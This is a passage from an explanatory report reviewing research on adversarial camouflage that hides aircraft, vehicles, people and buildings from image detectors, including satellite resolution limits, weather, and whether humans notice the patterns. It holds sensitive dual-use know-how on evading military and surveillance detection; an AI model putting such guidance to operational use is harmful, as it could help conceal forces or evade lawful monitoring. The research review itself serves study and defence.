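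Patterned ground hid aircraft much better. Ten of the 20 detectors gave none of the 18 aircraft a score of 0.2 or more. An average can hide a few clear detections, but Mask R-CNN's individual scores show little sign of this. The detector missed 12 aircraft altogether and scored the other six between 0.21 and 0.53, so an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would have seen only one.

The layout partly explains this success. In the digital tests, the researchers placed the CBA squares beside the aircraft, and YOLOv3's average precision stayed at 0.754. In the physical test, the model aircraft stood on the pattern, which surrounded them completely. The researchers also put AP-PA patterns of the same size in the same position under the model aircraft, and report that these barely changed the predictions. AP-PA patterns are vivid too, so a busy background alone probably doesn't explain the result,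 although the comparison consists only of example pictures.

The pattern computed on the smallest YOLOv5 also transferred well. Seven other detectors, including Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, found none of the aircraft. Lian and colleagues report that average confidence stayed below about 0.21 in these tests, but their full results include a score of 0.391 for the medium-sized YOLOv5. The pattern computed on YOLOv2 transferred badly, and YOLOv3 still scored 0.879 against it. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector can provide only limited information for computing a pattern.

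At 1:400, a 40-metre airliner is 10 cm long, and a sheet of A4 paper represents an area of 84 by 119 metres. A full-size pattern for that airliner would need to be at least as big as the aircraft, or about 1,600 square metres. Someone would have to paint it on the apron or lay it out in sections before the aircraft arrived, and it would protect the aircraft only while the aircraft stayed there. The group did not test the pattern at a larger scale. When a 10 cm model is photographed, there is also almost no air between it and the camera.

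### Rooftops

There seems to be no dedicated study of printed patterns that hide a building from a detector. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, a 2023 survey of attacks on overhead imagery, reports that much of the research on attacking detectors now concerns physical attacks. The physical tests described here all used vehicles or aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues mention that nets conceal buildings badly, but they did not try a patch on a building.

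In some ways a building should be easier to hide than a car. Its roof is large, often flat, and never moves, so a designer could compute a pattern from photographs of that building. Nobody has shown that the proportions from the aircraft study apply to buildings, but if they do, a warehouse 60 by 40 metres would need a patch of 6 by 4 or 12 by 8 metres, which a painter or a printer of advertising banners could easily make.

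Programs that map buildings often use segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing a box around the object as detectors do. Shrestha and colleagues found that their vehicle decals worked better against segmentation programs than against detectors, beating the control by up to 12 percentage points. But they also found that the decals worked by suppressing the evidence for a vehicle beneath the decal itself. A patch that did the same on a warehouse might remove a small rectangle from the map and leave the rest of the roof correctly labelled.

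A building also appears in older images and on maps. An analyst comparing a new photograph with last year's would notice that the detector had missed a warehouse, but wouldn't find an empty parking space unusual.

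## How much of a pattern survives distance, weather and a satellite camera?

The Adelaide team filmed its printed roof patches from 40 and 60 metres up. A satellite's camera may be 500 kilometres away, and it records far less detail. The usual measure of detail in an overhead image is its ground sampling distance, the width of ground covered by one pixel:

pixels across a pattern = width of the pattern ÷ ground sampling distance

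The roof patch measures 1189 by 841 mm, which is about 10 by 7 pixels at 12.5 cm per pixel and about 4 by 3 at 30 cm. Its design is 200 by 160 dots, each about 6 by 5 mm on the roof. A 30 cm pixel covers about 2,900 of these dots and records only their average colour, so fine red and green speckle becomes a dull brown. If the dots varied independently, the contrast between neighbouring pixels would be about 54 (√2,900) times lower than the contrast between neighbouring dots. Real patches lose less contrast because the roughness penalty makes neighbouring dots similar.

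The patch had already lost much of its detail in the digital tests. Woo and Lee paste it into a street photograph, then shrink the whole image to 256 by 256 pixels before running YOLOv3. If the photograph shows 32 metres of street, each pixel covers 12.5 cm, and the 200 by 160 design reaches the detector as about 10 by 7 pixels. A pattern that coarse can therefore probably still work. At 30 cm per pixel, the patch shrinks to 4 by 3 pixels, and it is less clear that this is enough. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark one, so only two such pairs fit along the patch.

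### The sharpest commercial satellites in 2026

In March, Spatial Source's *Geoimage announces global access to SpaceEye-T* (2026) reported that the satellite offers 25 cm per pixel and that its Korean operator calls it the highest-resolution commercial optical satellite available. By November, Apollo Mapping's *Featured Product* was advertising images at the same resolution from two SuperView Neo-1 satellites.

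The company Albedo tried to capture images at 10 cm resolution with a satellite launched in March 2025. According to Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026), the gyroscopes that steered the satellite failed before the team had finished focusing the telescope, and the company later lost contact with the satellite. Albedo says that only billion-dollar government systems had reached that resolution before. An army hiding from a rival's spy satellites may therefore face sharper images than those sold commercially.

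Finer figures in sales material need some care. SkyFi, which sells images from many suppliers, offers "15 cm HD" pictures, but these are 30 cm images that software has sharpened. Its 7.5 cm images come from aircraft. (The 11 cm that Jewett (2026), in *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, reports is for a radar satellite, which doesn't record colour at all.)

A satellite's headline resolution usually applies only to its grey image. SI Imaging Services, which operates SpaceEye-T, gives 25 cm for the grey band but 1 metre for the colour bands. For the American WorldView Legion satellites, Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* gives 34 cm and 1.36 metres. Software can lay the coarse colour over the sharp grey image, which makes the colours look sharper than they are. The table compares the roof patch with a 40-metre square of patterned ground,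 roughly the size an airliner would need.

| Image | Ground per pixel | Roof patch, in pixels | Patterned ground, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.5 cm | 16 × 11 | 533 × 533 |
| SpaceEye-T, grey | 25 cm | 5 × 3 | 160 × 160 |
| WorldView Legion, grey | 34 cm | 3 × 2 | 118 × 118 |
| SpaceEye-T, colour | 1 m | 1 × 1 | 40 × 40 |
| WorldView Legion, colour | 1.36 m | less than 1 | 29 × 29 |

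The roof patch is therefore a single pixel in the colour image. Its reds and greens could still show up in the grey image if they differ in brightness, but any part of the pattern that relied on hue alone would be lost. A designer expecting satellites would do better to compute the pattern in shades of grey.

Large patterns keep much more of their detail. At 30 cm per pixel, a warehouse roof of 60 by 40 metres spans 200 by 133 pixels, nearly as many as the design file for the car patch. A car wrapped from end to end falls in between, at about 18 by 7 grey pixels from SpaceEye-T. The designer still has to compute the shapes for the scale at which the camera will record them, as the shrunken aircraft patch in the Dutch-led study showed.

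### Blur, haze, viewing angle, shadow and compression

Pixel size is not the only limit on detail. Light spreads as it passes through a telescope, and the smallest separation at which two points remain distinct is about:

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the telescope

At a distance of 500 km, a telescope 1 metre wide blurs together any detail finer than 34 cm in green light, even if the pixels are 25 cm wide. Poor focus and movement make the blur worse. While Albedo was steering its satellite with magnets after the first gyroscope fault, its images smeared across more than 50 pixels. At the intended 10 cm per pixel, that would be over 5 metres, longer than most cars.

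Haze reduces contrast at every scale, so making a pattern larger doesn't help. It blocks some of the light from the ground and adds scattered light. If a pattern has light areas of brightness 0.8 and dark areas of 0.2, and haze lets through 60% of the light and adds 0.2, the camera records 0.68 and 0.32. The difference falls from 0.60 to 0.36. Software can increase the contrast again, but this also amplifies the camera's noise.

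Satellites also photograph the ground at an angle. SpaceEye-T normally tilts by up to 30 degrees and can reach 45. At 45 degrees, ignoring the Earth's curvature, the longer distance widens each greyscale pixel from 25 to 35 cm, and the slant stretches it to 50 cm along the line of sight. The roof patch shrinks from about 5 by 3 pixels to about 3 by 2, and the unpatterned side of the car comes into view. If the ground is patterned too, a vehicle 3 metres tall hides the 3 metres of it directly behind the vehicle at this angle.

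On the street, the Adelaide roof patches worked about as well in full shade as in sunlight, or better. A shadow across half a patch could be worse, because its edge adds a strong line that the designer didn't plan. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they did not examine moving shadows or patches partly covered by buildings and trees. A designer could allow for some of this, because SpaceEye-T passes overhead at about 10:30 local time, so the direction of shadows in its images is predictable.

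Image compression then discards some of what the camera recorded. JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, drops much of the faint, fine variation within each block and often stores colour at half the resolution. At 25 cm per pixel, a block covers 2 by 2 metres of ground, so the whole roof patch can fit inside one. Broad areas of light and dark survive compression far better than speckle.

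### Does training for bad weather help?

Simulating bad weather while computing the pattern, as designers do with changes of angle and brightness, weakened the Adelaide patches. On the street images, Du and colleagues found that the roof patch cut objectness by an average of 0.712 of its original score when trained without simulated weather, and by 0.602 when trained with it. The weather-trained patch was still weaker when they added simulated weather to the test images, which ought to favour it, with a cut of 0.558 against 0.615. It was also weaker on the car park images in simulated weather, at 0.693 against 0.768.

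Woo and Lee repeated the street comparison and drew the same conclusion, but their mean average precision figures support the opposite one. In the table, a stronger attack is shown by a larger reduction in objectness and a lower mean average precision.

| Layout and test images | Objectness cut, trained without weather | Objectness cut, trained with weather | Precision, trained without weather | Precision, trained with weather |
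|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch, original | 73% | 54% | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Roof patch, simulated weather | 64% | 54% | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| Three strips, original | 86% | 79% | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Three strips, simulated weather | 78% | 72% | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Two side strips, original | 67% | 66% | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| Two side strips, simulated weather | 62% | 59% | 0.135 | 0.123 |

In all six rows, training without weather gives better results on objectness but worse results on precision than training with weather. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is true for comparisons between patched and plain cars but not between the two kinds of training.

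The measures can disagree because one averages the fall in each car's score, while the other depends on how the cars' scores rank against those of false alarms. Suppose two cars each score 0.9 without a patch. Patch A lowers their scores to 0.05 and 0.60, an average cut of 64%. Patch B lowers both to 0.40, a cut of 56%, so A looks stronger. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector still reports one car with patch A and none with patch B. If there is also a false alarm at 0.5, patch B reduces average precision more, to below 0.7, compared with 0.83 for patch A.

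Box position also matters, since a box too far off the car lowers precision but may still have a high objectness score. Woo and Lee mention such shifts, thresholds and the removal of duplicate boxes as reasons precision can behave differently from objectness. We can't tell from their figures which of these was responsible.

Du and colleagues also calculated average precision in a supplement, and like objectness, it showed that weather training made the patches worse. The two studies therefore contradict each other on average precision, even though they used images of the same street. The gap for the roof patch is under two percentage points, against a precision of 0.562 with no patch, and a different random starting pattern might reverse it. Settling the matter would take several patches of each kind.

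The simulated weather was also crude. Woo and Lee simulate snow by brightening the darker pixels, whereas real snow would bury a roof patch. Their fog is a layer of translucent white circles, and their darkening can turn an image almost black, which leaves the computer little to learn from. They suggest that such varied conditions pull the colours in inconsistent directions. The simulated weather also made cars harder to detect without any patch, lowering precision from 0.562 to 0.342. A designer can therefore learn little from these tests about how a printed patch would perform on a wet or misty day.

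### Military vehicles at long range

The longest-range experiment comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used existing films of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and an SUV, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They computed a faint pattern with full access to a YOLOv3 detector and added it digitally to the whole of each video frame, rather than painting it on the vehicles. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

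The researchers computed one version of the overlay on daytime thermal images taken at 1,500 metres and tested it at the seven other distances. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55, and a shuffled copy of the overlay left it at 0.46, so the arrangement of the pattern mattered. Precision fell from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1,000 metres, and from 0.69 to 0.15 at 2,500 metres, where the attack was least successful. The attack's complete success at 4,500 metres means little, because the detector scored only 0.10 there without it. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95% across distances, but its table gives 90%.

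The vehicles drove in circles 100 metres across, so the camera recorded them from every side and in changing positions. An overlay computed on two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven, reducing the detector's precision from 0.62 to 0.02. The detector's weakness evidently doesn't depend on the vehicle's size in the frame, its direction or its position.

A painted pattern would face a harder test than the overlay. When a vehicle moves three times as far away, its paint covers a ninth as many pixels, but the overlay keeps its size and sharpness because it never passes through the lens. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a camera's optics might not normally let through such fine detail. Using the overlay also requires access to the camera or its video stream, which makes it closer to hacking than to camouflage. The overlays were also specific to the sensor, and those computed for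 one kind of image cut precision by only 2% to 42% on another. The films contained no rain or haze.

### No test in a real satellite image

No one seems to have published a test in which they laid out a computed pattern, photographed it from a satellite and ran a detector on the image. Du and colleagues present their work as evidence of a threat to satellite image processing, but they took their pictures from a balcony and a drone. Lian and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had done little on physical attacks against satellite and aerial imagery, and their own physical tests used model aircraft. Hartnett and colleagues, whose printed patches failed in the desert, suggest that the real-world threat may be overstated.

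*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), the nearest thing to a satellite attack, describes paint mixtures chosen to mislead a program that looks for clouds in satellite images. The paints have to reflect the right amounts of light in both visible and invisible bands. The researchers tested them only digitally, citing several obstacles to a real test, and found that a detector using all the satellite's bands was well protected.

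Testing whether a pattern on the ground hides a vehicle would be easier now that customers can order satellite images of a chosen place at 25 cm resolution. The test could use the three-way comparison suggested for wrapped cars, with identical trucks parked on ground that has a computed pattern, a random pattern or no pattern.

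## Can a pattern fool a detector without catching a person's eye?

The patterned square that hid model aircraft from detectors would be one of the most conspicuous things on a real airfield. Even if a detector missed the aircraft standing on it, an analyst who opened the image would probably look there first. Other drivers and the police would notice a car covered in computer-generated blotches. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* questions whether adversarial patches count as camouflage at all, since they are easy to find.

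Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, points out that the features that make an object stand out to people don't apply to AI systems, whose features depend mostly on their training data. A pattern that fools people may therefore have no effect on an AI system, and vice versa, so the designer has to account for both at once.

The usual approach is to restrict the pattern's colours or shapes, which leaves the optimiser fewer options. A texture of 512 by 512 points has 786,432 colour values to adjust. Restricting it to uniform blocks of 16 by 16 points leaves 3,072. In principle this can only weaken the attack, but gradient descent rarely finds the best pattern available, so a restricted pattern sometimes works just as well.

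Researchers call a pattern "natural" in three senses. In the first, the pattern looks like ordinary decoration, so people see the car and think nothing of it. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, give the example of *itasha*, cars covered in anime characters. People notice these cars but take the designs for art, whereas the dizzying wraps on prototype cars are obviously meant to hide something. In the second sense, the pattern matches the colours of its background. In the third, people searching for the vehicle miss it or take longer to find it.

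A high rating for appearance doesn't show that people would miss the car, because raters have to see the car before they can judge it. Nobody overlooks a car ten metres away, so a driver avoiding roadside cameras can realistically hope only for a pattern that passes as decoration. Camouflage on a truck at the edge of a wood is meant to keep people from noticing the truck at all.

### Textures that look like decoration

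Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), from 2021, was an early attempt to consider people as well as detectors. A network's attention map shows which parts of an image contribute most to its output. DAS computes colours that weaken this map over a car and are also meant to avoid drawing human attention.

Results for DAS vary widely. In simulated tests reported in *CNCA*, DAS lowered the average AP@0.5 of six detectors only from 0.779 to 0.723, while a random texture lowered it to 0.678. *CNCA* attributes the small drop to DAS covering only part of the car. Xie and colleagues applied every pattern to all the visible surfaces, and in their tests DAS lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 0.479 to 0.120. The scenes also differed, but coverage probably explains much of the gap.

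People rated DAS no higher than FCA, whose only term for appearance is a penalty on roughness. In the survey for *CNCA*, 45 people rated the naturalness of cars from 1 to 5 and gave DAS 2.05 and FCA 2.11. In the study by Xie and colleagues, volunteers apparently used a scale up to 10 and gave DAS 2.55 and FCA 3.73.

CNCA uses a diffusion model, which has learned from captioned pictures what graffiti or snakeskin looks like. The user types a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti", and the software converts it into a set of numbers. CNCA adds a second set, which gradient descent adjusts to make YOLOv3 miss the car, and the diffusion model turns both sets into a texture. The texture tends to keep the look of the prompt because gradient descent does not adjust individual colours directly.

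The table shows the average AP@0.5 over six detectors in simulation and the ratings from the 45 people, most of whom were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks.

| Texture | Average AP@0.5 | Naturalness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.779 | 4.68 |
| CNCA | 0.495 | 2.84 |
| FCA | 0.650 | 2.11 |
| DAS | 0.723 | 2.05 |
| DTA | 0.541 | 1.86 |
| ACTIVE | 0.504 | 1.84 |

CNCA fooled detectors about as well as ACTIVE and looked better to people. But its rating of 2.84 is below the middle of the scale, and much closer to the ratings of the other adversarial patterns than to that of ordinary paint. In a test with 96 photographs of each 1:12 scale model car, CNCA lowered YOLOv3's score from 0.705 to 0.363 and RetinaNet's from 0.917 to 0.692.

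Limiting the size of the appended numbers keeps the texture close to the prompt. The researchers tried five limits with the graffiti prompt and asked people to rank the textures. Their "scores" appear to be average ranks, since the five add up to almost exactly 15, the sum of the ranks 1 to 5.

| Limit | YOLOv3's AP@0.5 | Average rank (5 = most natural) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
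| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

*CNCA* describes an inevitable trade-off, where a looser limit gives a stronger attack but a less natural texture. Only the first step in the table supports this. Above a limit of 0.5, the attack weakened and the texture generally looked worse too, perhaps because the diffusion model received inputs unlike its training data. The paper's gallery of prompts lists this texture at 0.479, the result for a limit of 1, although a limit of 0.5 did better on both measures. With one texture per setting, small differences could be due to chance.

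### Patterns in the colours of the background

Xie and colleagues start from the background instead. Their method, UYE, first computes a base pattern that comes as close as possible, on average, to images of simulated streets. It then changes the colours to draw an attention map away from the car. The map comes from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, so the designer doesn't need to choose a target detector. Two penalties restrain the changes:

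loss = attention on the car + δ × change from the base pattern + λ × loss of naturalness + roughness

There is no formula for naturalness, so the team asked GPT-4o to rate 5,000 images of camouflaged vehicles and trained a smaller network to reproduce its ratings. With suitable instructions, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of 20 volunteers. The correlation is between average ratings for seven patterns, some of them garish, so it shows only that GPT-4o ranks very different patterns roughly as people do.

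The next table gives AP@0.5 for three detectors in simulation, GPT-4o's rating, and a gaze figure from DeepGaze, which predicts where people will look. A lower gaze figure means the car attracts less attention.

| Pattern | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | Grounding DINO | GPT-4o rating | Predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted car | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 5.23 | 0.244 |
| Base pattern only | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 | 5.60 | 0.272 |
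| UYE without the two penalties | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.040 | 3.78 | 0.395 |
| Full UYE | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 5.86 | 0.360 |

The penalties roughly doubled or tripled the detectors' scores, but the scores stayed low. Copying the street's colours, as the base pattern does, had a modest effect on two detectors and a larger one on Grounding DINO.

The evidence on human perception is much weaker. GPT-4o rated the UYE car as more natural than an unpainted one, which is hard to believe, and UYE had been optimised against a copy of GPT-4o's judgement. DeepGaze predicted that the UYE car would attract about 50% more attention than the unpainted car. Human volunteers gave UYE 6.02, slightly below the 6.13 they gave DAC, an older method.

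UYE also did poorly in the scale-model test, which used a toy truck covered in printed paper. Grounding DINO's score fell from 0.922 to 0.802, but YOLOv8's rose from 0.739 to 0.838, so the camouflage made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to find. Xie and colleagues still rank UYE first overall, because half of their combined mark comes from GPT-4o's rating.

Military designers usually begin with a fixed set of colours. Some have arranged shades close to those of NATO camouflage nets into patterns that make a detector miss the object, detect it with lower confidence, or report many low-confidence false detections. But a cluster of false detections may draw an analyst to the area.

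The patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, which transferred well between versions of YOLO, keep their colours completely fixed. The Fraunhofer researchers who designed them scatter 256 points, called seeds, over a square, and give each seed a colour from a palette such as woodland or desert. Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest seed, and the result resembles splinter camouflage. The optimiser moves only the seeds, so it has 512 numbers to adjust. To obtain slopes, the software blends the colours slightly:

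weight of seed *i* = exp(−*d*ᵢ/0.001) / sum over *k* of exp(−*d*ₖ/0.001)

Here *d* is the distance from the pixel to the seed, on a scale where the square is 1 wide. A pixel 0.100 from its nearest seed and 0.102 from the next takes about 88% of its colour from the nearer one. Moving a seed slightly therefore changes the colours near the edges of its cell, and the optimiser can track how this affects the detector.

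In the tests on computer-generated people, the detector's average precision with night colours was 0.70 for a random arrangement of cells and 0.26 for the optimised one. With forest colours, the figures were 0.60 and 0.29. A detector can therefore be vulnerable to a pattern that has no vivid colours.

However, the layout works only with its own colours. When the researchers swapped one palette for another, the effect almost disappeared. Changing a single colour could raise the detector's precision by up to about 0.17. An army would have to compute its woodland and desert versions separately, and fading or mud might weaken either. The researchers say that people can't distinguish the optimised patterns from ordinary ones of the same type, which is plausible, but they did not test this with observers. Even if it is true, the wearer would be only as hard to see as someone in ordinary splinter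 camouflage.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, let the colours vary but penalise those that stray from military shades. Their pattern is also for clothing, to hide people from drones:

loss = detection + λ × (distance from the nearest military colours + departure from a target level of contrast)

The contrast term compares the variation within small areas of the pattern with a chosen value, so the pattern becomes neither flat nor speckled. In simulation, Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors used in training, missed the person in 93% of images. The same pattern had a success rate of 66% when transferred to YOLOv8 and 40% when transferred to YOLOv3.

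The colour and contrast terms raised the pattern's measured colour similarity to its surroundings from 64% to 75%. Yan and colleagues don't report the success rate without those terms, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the terms lowered it. They also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and ran detectors on drone footage of the wearer, but they did not ask people to look for the wearer in the footage.

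### Recolouring a vehicle to match its surroundings

The fullest study of background matching for vehicles is *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (March 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University. Their software takes a photograph, the vehicle's outline and a reference area, and uses a diffusion model to repaint the vehicle in the photograph in the style of that area.

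The reference area can be the strip of ground immediately around the vehicle, but a moving vehicle would then need repainting wherever it stopped. The researchers therefore also tried a common element of the whole scene, such as a field for farmland, grass for a motorway or sky for a flying aircraft. For car parks they chose trees, so the car matched the trees in the picture but not the asphalt around it.

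Training has two stages because an untrained model often fails to draw the car in the right place. A detector would then report nothing, and the software would wrongly count this as successful camouflage. In the first stage, the model therefore learns only to recolour the vehicle. The second stage adds the detector. For overhead images matched to the surroundings, with Faster R-CNN as the target, the loss is:

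loss = 10 × change in lightness + 7.5 × difference in style + 1 × error in the background + 7.5 × drift in colour + 1 × detection

The first term preserves the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, which keeps the shape of the bodywork visible. The style term compares features of the vehicle with those of the reference area. Colour drift is how far the colours in the second stage have moved from those learned in the first. Detection is lowest when the detector classes the vehicle as background.

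The tests of the method used 728 overhead images from New Zealand, at 12.5 cm per pixel, and 400 photographs of vehicles from COCO. The table gives AP@0.5 before any change to the vehicle, after recolouring alone, and after the full method. All the tests are white-box.

| Images | Colours matched to | Detector | Original | Recoloured only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 0.983 | 0.924 | 0.183 |
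| Overhead | Scene element | Faster R-CNN | 0.983 | 0.772 | 0.275 |
| Overhead | Surroundings | ViTDet | 0.978 | 0.852 | 0.137 |
| Overhead | Scene element | ViTDet | 0.978 | 0.529 | 0.111 |
| COCO | Surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 0.856 | 0.672 | 0.150 |
| COCO | Scene element | Faster R-CNN | 0.856 | 0.651 | 0.166 |
| COCO | Surroundings | ViTDet | 0.914 | 0.736 | 0.192 |
| COCO | Scene element | ViTDet | 0.914 | 0.721 | 0.125 |

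(The supplement, which supplies the recolouring-only figures, appears to swap the full method's results for the two sets of images. The last column here follows the paper's main tables.)

In the first row, matching the colours of the ground accounts for only about 7% of the total drop for Faster R-CNN. The rest comes from the second stage, which optimises against the detector. ViTDet was more sensitive to colour, and recolouring the vehicle to match a scene element alone produced about half of its drop.

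The overhead patterns trained on Faster R-CNN transferred well to other models. Averaged across the two ways of choosing colours, ViTDet's score fell to 0.337, YOLOv5's from 0.974 to 0.323 and YOLOv8's from 0.954 to 0.193. Vision-language models correctly identified whether an image contained a vehicle 96% of the time before the attack and 11% after it. Transfer was generally weaker on the COCO photographs, where YOLOv8's score fell from 0.907 to 0.390. The paper does not report results for recolouring alone on these other models, so ordinary colour matching may account for part of the drop.

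These results are for edited photographs, and the edits couldn't all be painted onto one car because the software edits each photograph separately and can give the same car different colours when it is seen from another side. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. They pasted camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons, and Faster R-CNN scored 0.382 on them, compared with 0.995 on the plain vehicles. But each vehicle still appeared from its original angle.

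The penalty on lightness also limits how well a vehicle can blend in. A white car in a dark field tends to stay pale, with a green tint. In the paper's comparison, the vehicle's hues closely match those of the reference area, but visible differences remain.

The projector test on 3D-printed models used only 15 images and took place in near-darkness. Its perfect success rate also depends on strict thresholds. A detection counted only if it scored above 0.948 on the overhead scenes or 0.806 on the COCO scenes. Some overhead vehicles may have scored as high as 0.55, and some COCO vehicles as high as 0.71, so an operator using a threshold of 0.5 might have seen a few of them. The overhead vehicles matched to their surroundings would still have been hidden, because they all scored below 0.22.

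The human study compared the new patterns with two older methods, AdvCAM and Diff-PGD. Participants saw three versions of a vehicle and chose the one that best matched the reference area. They chose the new method in 53.1% of cases when the reference was the surroundings and in 85.3% when it was a scene element, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On overhead images matched to the surroundings, which produced the headline fall from 0.983 to 0.183, the new method only tied with Diff-PGD.

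The questionnaire marked each vehicle with a box, so participants did not have to find it. In a second study, participants compared the full method with weakened versions of it and chose the result that looked most natural in the scene. They picked the full method 71.4% of the time on overhead images and 94.6% of the time on COCO. Neither study tested whether the repainted vehicle was harder to see than the original, so the evidence for the paper's claim of stealth is how well the colours matched.

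### Fewer colours and altered bodywork

Another group from Carnegie Mellon and the Army laboratory studied camouflage that also has to be cheap and usable (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024, *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*). They limited the texture to blocks about 15 cm wide, which someone could apply as stickers, left the windows clear, and took five colours from typical backgrounds. They also let the optimiser push parts of the bodywork outwards, up to a set limit and equally on both sides.

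They measured success as follows:

success = (vehicles newly missed − vehicles newly found) ÷ vehicles found before

All the tests were simulations, first in the renderer used for the optimisation and then in a more realistic one. The percentages are averages over three detectors.

| Design | Renderer used for optimisation | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Any colours, whole vehicle | 96% | 70% |
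| Any colours, windows clear | 76% | 44% |
| Five colours in blocks, windows clear | 13% | 45% |
| Five colours in random blocks, whole vehicle | 3% | 20% |
| Ordinary paint, altered shape | 90% | 79% |
| Five colours in blocks, altered shape | 89% | 78% |

In the more realistic renderer, the practical five-colour texture hid far fewer vehicles than the unrestricted one, but about as many as a texture that could use any colours and left the windows clear. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from leaving the windows clear. In the original renderer, limiting the colours reduced the number of hidden vehicles far more. The reason for this difference is unclear.

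Changing the shape as well brought the success rate back up to 78%, but it made the bodywork look strange. These designs also cover the windows, because the researchers found it hard to divide a deformed car into meaningful parts. Some of the recovery must therefore come from covering the glass, which would block the driver's view.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing a car's shape alone works less well than changing its texture. That holds in the first renderer, but in the more realistic one a reshaped car in ordinary paint beat even the unrestricted texture, by 79% to 70%. Adding the five-colour texture to a reshaped car did reduce the deformation needed, from a limit of 0.4 in ordinary paint to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

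The detectors were fairly weak on real photographs, with an average precision of 0.50 to 0.63, because they had learned from simulated ones. The study did not test how the cars looked to people, who may notice a visibly swollen car with a dull pattern at least as easily as a normal car with a vivid one.

### Do people actually miss the vehicle?

The standard way to test ordinary military camouflage is to show volunteers scenes containing a soldier and record how long they take to find the soldier and how often they succeed. Duijnhouwer (2026) notes in *Hiding in Plain Parameters* that such experiments cover only a few hand-picked patterns, and that the alternative, automated scoring, may not reflect human perception.

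Using a detector instead of people to judge camouflage is especially risky for adversarial patterns, because they are designed to make the detector fail where a person would succeed. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites evidence that YOLO can replace human observers when judging camouflage, although the two disagreed at close range about patterns with high contrast or shapes that break up the outline. But if YOLO misses a car with an adversarial pattern, that is very little evidence that a person would miss it too.

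One recent project asked people to search for vehicles with adversarial camouflage. A team from Tsinghua and Peking universities published it in *Nature Communications* on 26 October 2026, comparing the camouflage to that of octopuses and cuttlefish, which change colour to suit their surroundings. According to Antipov (2026), in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI"), the system, CephCam, films its surroundings and picks out the main colours. It then computes a pattern that matches those colours and disrupts detectors, and displays it on screens attached to the vehicle.

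In the first human experiment, 107 volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how well cars with different camouflage blended into their surroundings. In the second, 112 people searched for cars in pictures of various landscapes. They correctly found fewer cars with CephCam than with the strongest alternatives, and took longer to respond. Antipov reports that both differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance doesn't measure their size. A delay of a tenth of a second, for example, could be statistically significant but too short to matter in the field.

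This is better evidence than the naturalness ratings because the participants had to find the cars themselves. But they searched digital images, not real landscapes. The physical prototype was a 1:12 Land Rover with a camera at the top of the windscreen and three OLED screens, on the bonnet, doors and roof. A server with ten graphics cards did the heavier computing. A full-size version would also have a viewpoint problem, because observers on opposite sides of a car see it against different backgrounds. Matching only the main colours reduces this problem if the surroundings look similar in every direction.

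A search experiment should include pictures with no vehicle, so that researchers can tell whether people are finding vehicles or guessing. It should also compare the adversarial pattern with a random arrangement of the same colours, as the Voronoi tests on detectors did. If people take equally long to find both, the computed layout has fooled the detector without making the vehicle easier for people to spot.

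Whether a muted pattern is worth the weaker effect on detectors depends on how often people look at the images. Suppose that a detector screens drone footage, as Adhikari and colleagues expected, and that analysts check everything it flags and a share *q* of the rest:

chance of discovery = chance that the detector finds the vehicle + chance that it doesn't × *q* × chance that a person spots it

In an invented example, a detector finds a vividly patterned truck 10% of the time and a muted one 30% of the time. A person looking at the image spots the vivid truck 95% of the time and the muted one 40%. If analysts check a tenth of the images the detector didn't flag, the vivid truck is found about 19% of the time overall and the muted one 33%. If they check half, the vivid truck is found 53% of the time and the muted one 44%. The muted pattern is the better choice when analysts check more than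 about 35% of the unflagged images.

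## How easily can the other side learn to spot the pattern?

A vivid pattern may confuse the detector it was designed to fool but still be easy for other software to find, because little else in the scene looks like it. Whoever runs the detector can train a second one to look for the patterns, or retrain the original to recognise vehicles despite the paint.

### Van Etten's patch detector

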